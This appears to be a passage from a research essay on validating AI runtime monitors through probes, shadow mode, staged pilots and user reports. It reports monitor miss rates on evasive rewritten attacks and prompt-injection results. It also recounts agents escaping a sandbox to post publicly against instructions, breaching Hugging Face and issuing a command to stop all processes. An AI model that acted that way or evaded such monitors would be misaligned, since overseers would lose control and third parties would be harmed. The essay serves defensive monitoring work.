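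The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. If a harmful request takes up 50 tokens in an input of 900,000, it gets less than 0.01% of the weight in the average. This probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. An attention probe, which gives more weight to the tokens it treats as important, missed 10.0% of the short attacks and 87.9% of the long ones.

The team compared several remedies. Training an attention probe on long inputs reduced its miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. The alternative was to change how the probe combines its scores. The design that the team selected for further experiments computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. If αⱼ is the weight of token j and vⱼ its score, the average for the stretch ending at token t is

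v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, summed over j from t − 9 to t

and the score for the whole input is the largest v̄ₜ. A short harmful request can now produce a high score however much harmless text surrounds it. Although the team trained this probe only on short inputs, it missed just 3.0% of long attacks.

Taking the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a long harmless input has many stretches that might look suspicious. One probe that used the highest score of individual tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless inputs. The selected probe flagged 1.2%. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs with a language model, produced another good design, which missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless inputs.

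| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten to evade monitors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, short training | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, with long training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
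| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The attention probe trained on short inputs raised no false alarms on long harmless inputs, so an operator who looked only at its alerts would have seen nothing wrong. Its overall error was also low, at 3.5%. In this figure, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, so an operator could infer little from it about how well the probe detects any one category of attack.

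The table also shows weaknesses that the new design did not fix. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several messages and 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten to evade detection. It missed barely fewer of the rewritten attacks than the older attention probe did. Rewriting can accidentally make an attack harmless, so the team counted a rewritten attack as successful only if Gemini's reply was at least as harmful as the reply a version without safety training gave to the original request.

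Kramár and colleagues also tried sending cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the selected probe was uncertain. This combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped.

The team set the thresholds on separate validation data and tested on data that differed from both the training and validation data. It revised its method once, increasing the weight on misses from 1 to 5 after the original weighting led to very high miss rates. The change was probably sensible, but it shows how hard it is to settle every choice in advance.

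Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment. The error rates above come from the test sets, so they do not measure how well the deployed probes perform against real attackers.

### Building cases from real incidents

One reply to the objection about realism is to copy real attacks that monitors have missed. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, did this at Sangfor Technologies, a security company whose guard model screens requests and replies for its customers. Between April and June 2026, the team selected six threats that had got past the guard model in live use. Some were disguised versions of familiar harmful requests, and others belonged to categories the guard had not learned to recognise, such as helping people gamble. The team built test sets for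 these threats mainly from real traffic and also scored each guard on six public benchmarks.

Sangfor's original guard had an average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 85 out of 100 on the public benchmarks and 58 on the six threats from live traffic. The gap is partly due to the team picking threats that this guard had missed. But an outside model, Qwen3Guard-8B, also dropped, from 86 to 66. Its lowest score, 21, was for misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Guard models built elsewhere may not treat that as harmful, in which case a low score reflects a different policy rather than poor detection.

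Sangfor's process starts when its security staff confirm a new kind of miss and collect at least 30 examples. Language models use these to generate about 4,000 training cases, including harmless ones that resemble the attacks, and the team retrains the guard. It keeps the collected examples out of the test sets. After six rounds, the guard's average score on the six threats had risen from 58 to 98. Its average on the public benchmarks rose only from 85 to 87, so those benchmarks alone would have revealed almost nothing about the original weakness or the repair.

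Ming and colleagues, some of whom work for Sangfor, also tested whether the improvement carried over to attacks from other sources. They reproduced three published attacks that used similar disguises but were not used in the retraining. The guard's scores on these rose from 71–82 to 92–97. After two attempts at the process, the guard still failed to handle an attack in a language for which little training data exists.

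Tests with planted attacks can show where a detection rate is likely to hold. In Liu's comparison, Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. It had been trained on agent-style inputs, and its training data did not overlap with the benchmarks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 82% of attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 38% in BIPIA. A team monitoring an agent's tool outputs could reasonably choose it and then, as Liu recommends, test it on outputs from the team's own agent. Liu still treats the measured detection rates as upper bounds, because an attacker who knows which detector is in use can adapt to it.

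When a threat has no confirmed cases, testers have no real incidents to copy and can only plant simulated ones. If a monitor's detection rate varied widely between simulations written independently by different teams, the rate would mostly reflect who wrote the test.

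## The case for staged pilots on live traffic

In a staged pilot, developers release a monitor to successively larger groups, using the results from each group to decide whether to expand to the next. Developers can use planted attacks to test how a monitor handles invented cases. The argument for pilots is that only live use shows what people ask an AI system to do, how many false alarms those requests trigger, and how people respond to alerts.

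The mix of tasks alone can determine whether a monitor is usable. One detector Liu tested wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 30% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. Its overall false-alarm rate would be about 3.5% if nine in ten inputs were web pages and the rest tool outputs, but about 27% if those proportions were reversed. Laboratory tests can't show which rate applies, because the mix depends on the customers.

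Responses to a monitor are just as hard to invent. A person who sees an alert may check the action carefully, approve it unread, reword the request or switch the monitor off. Agents also vary in how they respond. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while its long-task model often kept looking for a way around it.

Hospitals test diagnostic software in a similar way, and have found that performance can drop sharply on live cases. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted whether infants had a blockage causing a swollen kidney. Its ability to separate infants with a blockage from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients. Ordinary differences in the data caused the drop, without any attack on the model. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was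 blocked, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live cases.

Staging limits the damage a bad monitor can do before anyone notices. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) advise organisations to define acceptance criteria before release, express them as rates over many runs, and prepare a way to roll back. They also recommend keeping full session logs at least until the rollout ends. Criteria written after release are much less useful, because a team that wants to ship can find almost any result acceptable. Without an agreed standard, each developer has to derive the criteria from what a stage can measure.

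### Replay of past logs

The easiest stage is to run the monitor over stored sessions. This affects no users, and the team can repeat it at every threshold. It measures the share of sessions flagged, the kinds of task that get the most flags, and the amount of compute the monitor uses.

Anthropic's first classifiers show that a developer needs this stage even after a monitor has performed well against attacks. The prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts by paid testers, none of whom found a technique that worked across all ten forbidden questions. But it also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The team expanded its description of permitted content, trained smaller classifiers and reset the thresholds to catch as many planted attacks as possible while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of false alarms on multi-turn WildChat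 conversations, with looser limits on two other datasets.

The improved classifiers, which covered chemical weapons, produced the 0.38-point rise in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That rise is only about 19 conversations, so from sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The subject matter also affects the result. Classifiers that the team built the same way, but with a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. The 0.38-point rise was also more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions, so a chemist would have met more refusals than average.

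Replaying logged traffic can't show how an agent or a user would have responded to a block, since nothing was blocked in the recorded sessions. The logs also come from earlier users and often from an earlier model. A reasonable condition for moving from replay to a live pilot is that the monitor flags the known incidents in the logs and that reviewers can handle the volume of alerts. If a service processes a million actions a day and its reviewers can check 500 alerts a day, the monitor can flag at most 0.05% of actions. If it flags more than that, or if most of the false alarms fall on one group of legitimate users, developers should retrain the monitor or change its threshold before the pilot.

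### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the monitor runs on live traffic and records its verdicts, but nobody acts on them. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* says silent trials can be used to measure performance at a particular site, choose thresholds and test whether the software fits into existing work. For a runtime monitor, shadow mode also shows whether verdicts arrive before the monitored action finishes, whether the monitor receives all the expected inputs, and how the alert rate changes from week to week.

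Anthropic ran the successor to its classifiers in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system flagged 0.05% of queries. A lightweight probe screened all traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more compute. The share passed on largely determines how much compute such a system needs, and a developer can't know that share without realistic traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the added compute was roughly 1%.

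Anthropic also describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which is the difference between 0.38% and 0.05%. This comparison flatters the new system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives production refusal rates for four systems, including Anthropic's own later implementation of the previous generation:

| System | Refusals on production traffic | Computing overhead, previous generation = 100 |
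|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design's refusal rate is about 32% lower than 0.073%, but two intermediate designs had even lower rates. The large, well-supported gain is in cost. The refusal rates come from separate deployments, so they can't establish which design would raise fewer false alarms on the same traffic.

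The 0.05% figure also covers all flagged queries, without separating harmful from harmless ones, so at most 5 queries in 10,000 were false alarms. That upper limit helps in judging whether customers would tolerate the system. The month of shadow running produced no figure for missed attacks. Anthropic's evidence on those comes from a separate test, in which people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness.

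Hospitals can often check a model's predictions without extra labeling, because the actual outcome becomes known in the course of care. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted how long children would stay in hospital, while the researchers hid its predictions from the clinicians. After six months and 1,052 admissions, they could compare each prediction with the actual stay. An agent's session rarely has an outcome that shows whether a flag was correct, so reviewers have to label the flagged actions.

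A monitor is ready to leave shadow mode when its alert rate has stayed stable for several weeks, its verdicts arrive in time and its coverage matches what the developer expected. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also requires developers to document how a medical system handles deliberately difficult inputs before it leaves the silent stage, a condition that would also suit AI monitors. Developers should send a monitor back if there is a large, unexplained gap between its replay and shadow results, as happened with the kidney model.

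### What blocking hides

For each flagged action, the operator sees either what happens when it goes ahead or what happens when the monitor stops it, never both. Once the monitor starts blocking, nobody observes what the blocked actions would have done, so the operator has to estimate precision from reviewers' opinions. Shadow mode shows the real consequences, but only by letting harmful actions go ahead.

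An operator can limit this drawback by adding the new monitor in shadow mode while the existing safeguards continue to block. It can also decide in advance that any alert about a severe and irreversible action goes to a person immediately. Acting on some of the monitor's verdicts slightly compromises the trial, but recording an attack and doing nothing would be hard to defend.

After blocking begins, the operator can let through a small random share of flagged actions that are easy to reverse. Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 such actions and the operator releases 50 at random, of which 4 cause damage. The estimated precision is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%. Because the 50 were chosen at random, the estimate applies to all 1,000. It doesn't apply to irreversible actions. The operator most needs an estimate for those, but never releases them.

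### Internal users

Employees are usually the first people whose work the monitor interrupts. They can supply labels that no log contains. For example, a tester can ask the programmer whether she meant the shared branches. Internal use also shows how quickly people respond to an alert, how often they override it, and whether the software around the monitor works. During the attack tests in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the output classifier correctly flagged harmful content, but an implementation error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens before the block took effect.

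OpenAI's account of its long-task model, published on 20 July 2026, gives the fullest public example of a developer sending a system back from this stage. OpenAI's evaluations had missed several failures that appeared during limited internal use. In one, staff asked the model to improve on the record in a public contest for training a small language model and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted publicly. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries, so restricting access to a few employees had not kept the effects inside the company.

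OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, added the monitor that reads whole sessions, and made the model's work easier for users to inspect. It restored limited access after replaying earlier cases with the new safeguards. Another reviewer might disagree with OpenAI's low severity ratings for some of the remaining misses. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and the command did no harm only because it timed out.

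Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the monitor. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions those weeks contained, and a circumvention that the monitor missed might not be counted. The model's training had changed at the same time, so the model may have misbehaved less. OpenAI also deliberately set the monitor to be conservative at first and has kept tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Each adjustment makes the earlier results a little less relevant.

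The sequence of pause, repair, replay and limited return is still a good template for this gate. A stricter version would define a serious failure beforehand and rerun each old case many times, scoring the monitor only on runs in which the model misbehaves again. Monitoring also has to begin before employees get access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, says the incident added urgency to OpenAI's work on monitoring and containment at all stages of training.

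### Volunteers

Volunteers bring tasks and websites that employees wouldn't think of. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a pilot, with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, of an extension that lets Claude act in the Chrome browser. Anthropic's reason was that internal testing can't reproduce how people browse or how malicious content appears in practice.

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested Claude against 123 planted prompt injections covering 29 scenarios. When Claude acted without asking for approval, 23.6% of them succeeded before Anthropic added new safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7% to 0%. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be wise to release such a product without completely reliable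 protection. To limit the exposure, Anthropic required users to approve high-risk actions by default and blocked the extension from whole categories of website, including financial services.

Anthropic then widened access in several steps. It published new results from planted attacks with the November 2025 expansion and again with the general release:

| Release | Users | Test | Attacks that succeeded with safeguards |
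|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 planted cases | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | About 1% (Opus 4.5) |
| General release, 2026 | All paid plans | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% to 0.3% (newer models) |

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* acknowledged that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk. By the general release, no attack in the original evaluation succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, even without the extra safeguards, so the company retired that evaluation. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that on the harder replacement, 16.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. The probes made little difference there, since 17.6% succeeded without them.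 November's low figure therefore depended heavily on which attacks Anthropic had used.

Replacing an exhausted test before releasing the product to everyone was good practice, but the published case for each of these releases relied on planted attacks. Anthropic hasn't said how many real attacks the pilot users encountered, how many the safeguards caught, or how often the safeguards interrupted harmless work. The pilot probably contributed, because Anthropic draws on real-world monitoring for the library of attacks it uses in training, but outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

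The choice of volunteers also limits what a pilot can measure. Anthropic asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose systems were neither safety-critical nor sensitive. It advised them to begin with trusted sites and avoid financial, legal and medical ones. These precautions sensibly protected users, but they also removed much of the traffic where a monitor matters most. Enthusiastic volunteers may also tolerate false alarms that would make ordinary customers switch the monitor off.

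A developer should therefore expand the pilot beyond volunteers only if the false-alarm rate is tolerable for each important kind of task and the monitor does well on planted attacks from the kinds of site that volunteers avoided. If a real attack succeeds or many users disable the monitor, the developer should return to an earlier stage.

### A limited share of customers

The developer can first make a trustworthy comparison between groups when it can randomly choose which customers get the monitor. The two groups will then differ only by chance in their skill, work and exposure to attackers. Employees and volunteers differ from later users in all three. Employees know the product and can ask its builders for help, while volunteers have chosen to try something unfinished. A developer can adjust for differences it has recorded, such as the share of coding tasks, but not for those it never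 measured, such as caution or patience.

The developer should assign people to groups by user, or by organisation where colleagues share files, because someone whose request the monitor blocks in one session may word their request differently in the next. Small effects take a lot of data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in abandoned sessions from 10% to 11%, a developer needs about 14,700 independent sessions in each group. Sessions from the same user are not fully independent, so a pilot with many sessions per user needs more.

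The best comparison is to run the monitor in both groups, with blocking in one and shadow mode in the other. The developer can then compare only the sessions in which the monitor raised a flag. Suppose it flags 200 sessions in each group, and damage follows in 30 of the shadow-mode sessions and 6 of the blocking ones. Blocking has prevented damage in roughly 24 sessions, and most of the flags were false alarms. The groups are comparable only up to the first flag in each session, since a blocked agent then does something else. This design also allows harm in the shadow group, so it suits only less serious threats or cases where other safeguards still block harmful actions.

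If withholding the monitor from half the customers is unacceptable, the developer can stagger the rollout. Three groups might receive the monitor in weeks 1, 3 and 5, in random order. The second and third groups serve as controls in weeks 1 and 2, and the third group remains a control in weeks 3 and 4. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the monitor's effect from that of a new model or a holiday. The developer should keep the monitor unchanged during the trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* calls for a "locked" model in the silent stage of medical trials, before the model can influence care.

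Randomized trials are expensive, and *AI as an intervention* recommends two cheaper steps before them in medicine, a silent trial and off-policy evaluation. Off-policy evaluation uses records of past decisions to estimate what a different decision rule would have achieved. It works only if similar cases received different decisions. A monitor that has always blocked everything above its threshold provides no such records, which is another reason to release a few flagged actions at random.

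The developer can extend the monitor to everyone if the trial shows less damage without an unacceptable loss of completed work. If damage hasn't fallen, the developer should find out whether the monitor is missing dangerous actions or whether users are overriding its alerts.

### Default for all

Making a monitor the default, as Anthropic did with auto mode, exposes it to all users, including people who never read the instructions and attackers who now have a reason to study it. Rare failures become visible at this scale, but the comparison group disappears unless the developer keeps a small random group on the previous safeguards. Although this is the last stage, the developer still needs a condition for going back, such as a confirmed severe miss or a sudden jump in alerts, and a quick way to restore the previous version. Huo and colleagues recommend matching each failure that users report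 to the session's log, so the team can see what the monitor received.

### When no attack comes

The main objection to pilots is that a pilot of practical size may include no real attacks. If one session in a million contains an attack, a pilot with 100,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of including none. The true rate during a pilot may be even lower, because an attacker gains little from targeting a product with 1,000 users. A pilot that turns up no attacks is therefore poor evidence that the monitor detects attacks or that attacks will stay rare after general release.

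A pilot with the same 100,000 sessions can still measure other things well. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1% of them, the pilot produces about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. The logs also show what share of actions reached the monitor and how long reviewers took to decide after an alert. If reviewers typically take four minutes and a deletion takes two seconds, an alert that doesn't hold the action can't prevent the deletion, whatever the detection rate. Reviewers may respond differently to a real emergency, but they are unlikely to decide within two seconds.

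A pilot can also reveal dangerous actions that involve no attacker. OpenAI's long-task model circumvented restrictions while doing work that OpenAI's staff had given it, and a small amount of internal use was enough to reveal the problem. Pilots are therefore much better for testing monitors against overeager or mistaken agents than against outside attackers. To test monitors against outside attackers, the developer can plant attacks among the pilot's live sessions, in test accounts where a successful attack would harm nobody. The pilot then supplies the realistic harmless traffic that McHugh found missing from the DARPA tests, though the attacks are still invented.

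## The case for reports from users and outsiders

The main argument for validating monitors with reports from users and outsiders is that these people can notice harm the monitor missed. A missed action raises no alert, and its log entry looks like thousands of harmless ones. But a person whose files have disappeared knows that something went wrong, even if the developer never anticipated the threat. Testers can plant only attacks they have thought of, and a pilot may end before a real attacker appears. Reports describe real failures and keep arriving for as long as people use the system.

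Outsiders can supply missing labels. For example, only a website's owner knows whether an agent had permission to open the site's files. Outsiders also have less reason than the developer to want the monitor to look good.

### What each channel can reveal

A complaint about a block may reveal a false alarm, while a complaint about harm that followed an action the monitor allowed may reveal a miss. Developers can learn of both through several channels:

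| Channel | What happens | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Refused permissions | The monitor allows an action, the agent asks the user to confirm it, and the user says no | Possible miss |
| Appeals | A user objects to a block | False alarm |
| Ratings | A user marks a reply as good or bad | Either, without showing which |
| Support tickets | A user describes a problem in words | Either |
| Bug bounties | A developer pays outsiders who find a way past the monitor | Miss |
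| Reports by affected third parties | Someone who may never have used the system reports harm from it | Miss |

All of these signals need interpretation. A user may refuse permission because the action is dangerous or because she has changed her mind. Bounty hunters choose where to look, so a successful report proves that the monitor can miss something but doesn't show how often it does in ordinary use. Someone who wanted help with a crime won't complain that the monitor failed to stop it, so developers have to rely on victims and bounty hunters for reports of deliberate misuse.

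Appeals give only an upper limit on a monitor's precision. Suppose a monitor blocks 1,000 actions, users appeal 100 of the blocks, and reviewers side with the user in 70 cases. At least 70 blocks were wrong, so precision is at most 93%. If the 900 blocks that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, precision would be only 30%. The true figure probably lies in between, since people are more likely to appeal when they think a block was a mistake. Reviewers could narrow the range by checking a random sample of the 900.

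Many reports never reach anyone who can use them. In the NIST workshops, Rao and colleagues heard from a participant who did not know where to report a problem with a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security weakness. They also cite research that found no central body to receive reports of serious flaws and little public information on whether developers offer appeals. If a customer complains to a company that built its product on another developer's model, that developer may never hear about it.

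### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an outside company detected an attack by OpenAI's agents while it was happening, and OpenAI did not. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses when the agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, found the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company had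 reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, which shows that its conventional security monitoring had raised alerts both before and after the attack:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Security tool flags unusual network scanning | Staff trace it to a cyber evaluation and advise that the evaluation need not stop |
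| 5 July | Alert after an internal service fails | Staff find that the service is compromised, take it offline and add restrictions; cyber evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Security tool flags unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
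| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |

Around 26 May, an internal team had also seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

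The 19 July alert was for later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The two companies made the connection by comparing records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Hugging Face could establish that an attack had happened but not who was behind it, while OpenAI had evidence that its agents had misbehaved but didn't yet know what damage they had done elsewhere.

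The incident provides little evidence about the detection rate of the monitors that OpenAI's customers rely on, because those monitors were not running. OpenAI had left out its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The evaluation also lacked auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks actions that need special permission. OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mostly in internal coding, so research evaluations like this one had little coverage.

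OpenAI claims that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session tested. These are useful checks on known misses, but OpenAI ran them after learning what the monitors had to find, and it gives no false-alarm rate alongside them. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the agents, and on 27 June staff decided not to. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

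OpenAI commissioned an analysis from two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All three OpenAI alerts in the table fall outside those dates, so the public account of what staff did about them comes mainly from OpenAI.

Hugging Face also reported a false alarm to providers of commercial AI models. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with those models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. A planted test might easily omit this case, because the text of a request doesn't show whether the sender is an attacker or someone investigating an attack.

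### From a report to a test case

A report becomes useful for validation once someone matches it to a log. Suppose the programmer tells the support team that branches have vanished from the shared server. The team records when this happened and what she had expected, and asks for permission to read the session. If the reporting form attaches a session identifier, the match takes seconds. A third party like Hugging Face has no identifier to give, so investigators have to compare times, addresses and accounts. The developer also has to keep its logs longer than reports usually take to arrive.

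An engineer can then trace the deletion through the monitoring system. The command may never have reached the classifier, which is a failure of coverage. The classifier may have received it and let it through, which is a miss if the deletion was dangerous. Or the classifier may have raised an alert that nobody acted on in time. The programmer sees the same result in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

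A reviewer who doesn't know the monitor's verdict should next decide whether the action was dangerous. The complaint is evidence but doesn't settle the question, because the programmer may have approved the deletion and forgotten. The reviewer also needs the whole session because, as Huo and colleagues point out, an agent can misunderstand an instruction at its first step and show no sign of it until much later. Finding that step takes work, because the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the failure.

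The team can now turn the session into a test by removing personal details and keeping the request, the earlier commands and anything else the monitor would have received. It should also write a harmless version in which the programmer clearly asks for the shared branches to be deleted. Otherwise, a monitor that blocked every deletion would pass.

Many teams stop before this point. Huo and colleagues observe that tools for inspecting agent sessions are usually separate from automated tests, so developers rarely turn the checks they make while investigating a failure into reusable tests. Sangfor's repair process, which started from confirmed misses, shows the benefit of continuing.

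A collection of reported failures can show whether an old failure has returned after an update, but not the monitor's detection rate in use, because it contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

### Estimating hidden cases from two sources

Developers can compare reports with the monitor's own findings to help estimate how many dangerous cases remain hidden. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

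Suppose reviewers confirm 60 dangerous cases among the monitor's alerts in one month. Users report 20 dangerous cases from the same month, and the monitor caught 12 of them, or 60%. If it is equally good at catching the cases that users didn't report, its 60 cases are 60% of the total, so there were about 100. The monitor and users together found 68 different cases, and neither found the other 32 or so.

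In general, if the monitor finds m cases, users find u, and b cases appear in both lists:

estimated detection rate = b / u

estimated total = mu / b

The developer doesn't have to search the millions of unflagged actions, but it does need correct labels, a reliable way to match reports to sessions, and two lists that cover the same period and the same kinds of case. If staff miss that a report and an alert refer to the same session, b is too small and the monitor looks worse than it is.

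Small numbers make the estimate imprecise. The 95% interval for 12 out of 20 runs from about 39% to 78%. With 60 cases found by the monitor, the total could therefore be from about 77 to 155.

More data would narrow that interval, but it wouldn't correct for a violation of the method's main assumption, which is independence. The monitor must be equally likely to flag a dangerous case whether or not users notice it. In practice, some cases are easier for both users and the monitor to catch. Users complain about a deleted database, and a classifier can easily recognise the deletion, but both may miss a quietly copied file.

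The following example has the same 60, 20 and 12 cases as before, but the true total is 150. Within each row, the monitor and the users find cases independently, and the last column gives the average overlap:

| Kind of case | True number | Monitor finds | Users find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 45 | 12 | 10.8 |
| Subtle | 100 | 15 | 8 | 1.2 |
| All | 150 | 60 | 20 | 12 |

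The developer sees only the totals in the last row and again estimates 100 cases and a detection rate of 60%. The true rate is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Users are more likely to report obvious cases, which the monitor is also good at detecting, so their reports make the monitor look better than it is.

If the developer could separate obvious from subtle cases, it could estimate each kind separately and add the results. In this example, that gives the correct total of 150, with 50 obvious cases and 100 subtle ones. But the average overlap for subtle cases is only 1.2. An overlap of three would give an estimate of 40 subtle cases instead of 100, and an overlap of zero would give no estimate. The method is therefore least reliable for subtle cases, which the developer knows least about.

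Blocking causes the opposite error. If the monitor stops a deletion, no branches disappear and the programmer has nothing to report. Suppose blocking prevents users from noticing 9 of the 12 shared cases. Users now report 11 cases, only 3 of which are on the monitor's list, so the estimated detection rate falls to 27% and the estimated total rises to 220, even though the monitor's ability to detect attacks hasn't changed. The method therefore suits a monitor in shadow mode much better than one that blocks.

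The developer must also keep the two lists separate. If users see the monitor's alerts, or staff search its records more carefully after a complaint, one list will influence the other and the overlap will be too large. The developer should save the monitor's verdicts before anyone reads the reports. Random audits of unflagged sessions are a better second source in principle, since the auditors don't wait for someone to notice harm, but they require far more reviewing when dangerous cases are rare.

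### Who reports, and when

People who send reports are not a representative sample of users. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, unless they are unhappy. For example, suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 500 of 10,000 users, and half of them answer a survey, compared with 2% of the other users. The developer receives 440 answers, and 57% of them come from wrongly blocked users, who make up only 5% of all users.

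A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. Dai and co-authors, cited by Rao and colleagues, note that people may not report a problem if reporting takes too much effort or they don't know they can. If one group of customers sends few complaints, the monitor may work well for them, or they may not know how to complain. Public collections of incidents are also selective, because they depend heavily on news coverage and each has its own criteria for inclusion.

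Delays in reporting make a monitor's recent performance look better than it is. Suppose a monitor misses ten cases every month and people eventually report all of them, but only half in the month they happen. At the end of June, the developer knows of five misses from June and more than five from each earlier month, so the monitor appears to have improved. A fair comparison would allow the same number of days for reports to arrive for each month. Even then, a steady count may only mean that people are taking as long as before to notice misses.

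Some harms go unnoticed by everyone they affect. When someone copies a file, the original stays in place, so its owner may not notice. An agent that slightly overcharges thousands of customers may give none of them a reason to complain, even though the total loss is large. Rao and colleagues cite Paeth and co-authors, who ask how incident databases can record harm spread across so many people that no individual could observe it. Developers would need to look for such harm in combined data, such as average prices before and after an update.

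Reports can also be false, and people can coordinate them. A group that wants a monitor to allow more could appeal against every block, including the correct ones. If 40 genuine appeals a month become 400 and the developer responds by lowering the monitor's sensitivity, the group has weakened the monitor without finding a technical flaw in it. The developer can guard against this by counting reviewed sessions instead of complaints and by checking whether many reports come from linked accounts. Reviewers still have to read every report, so false ones can delay the genuine ones. Detailed explanations of rejected appeals could also help an attacker learn what the monitor lets through.

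### When users liked the failure

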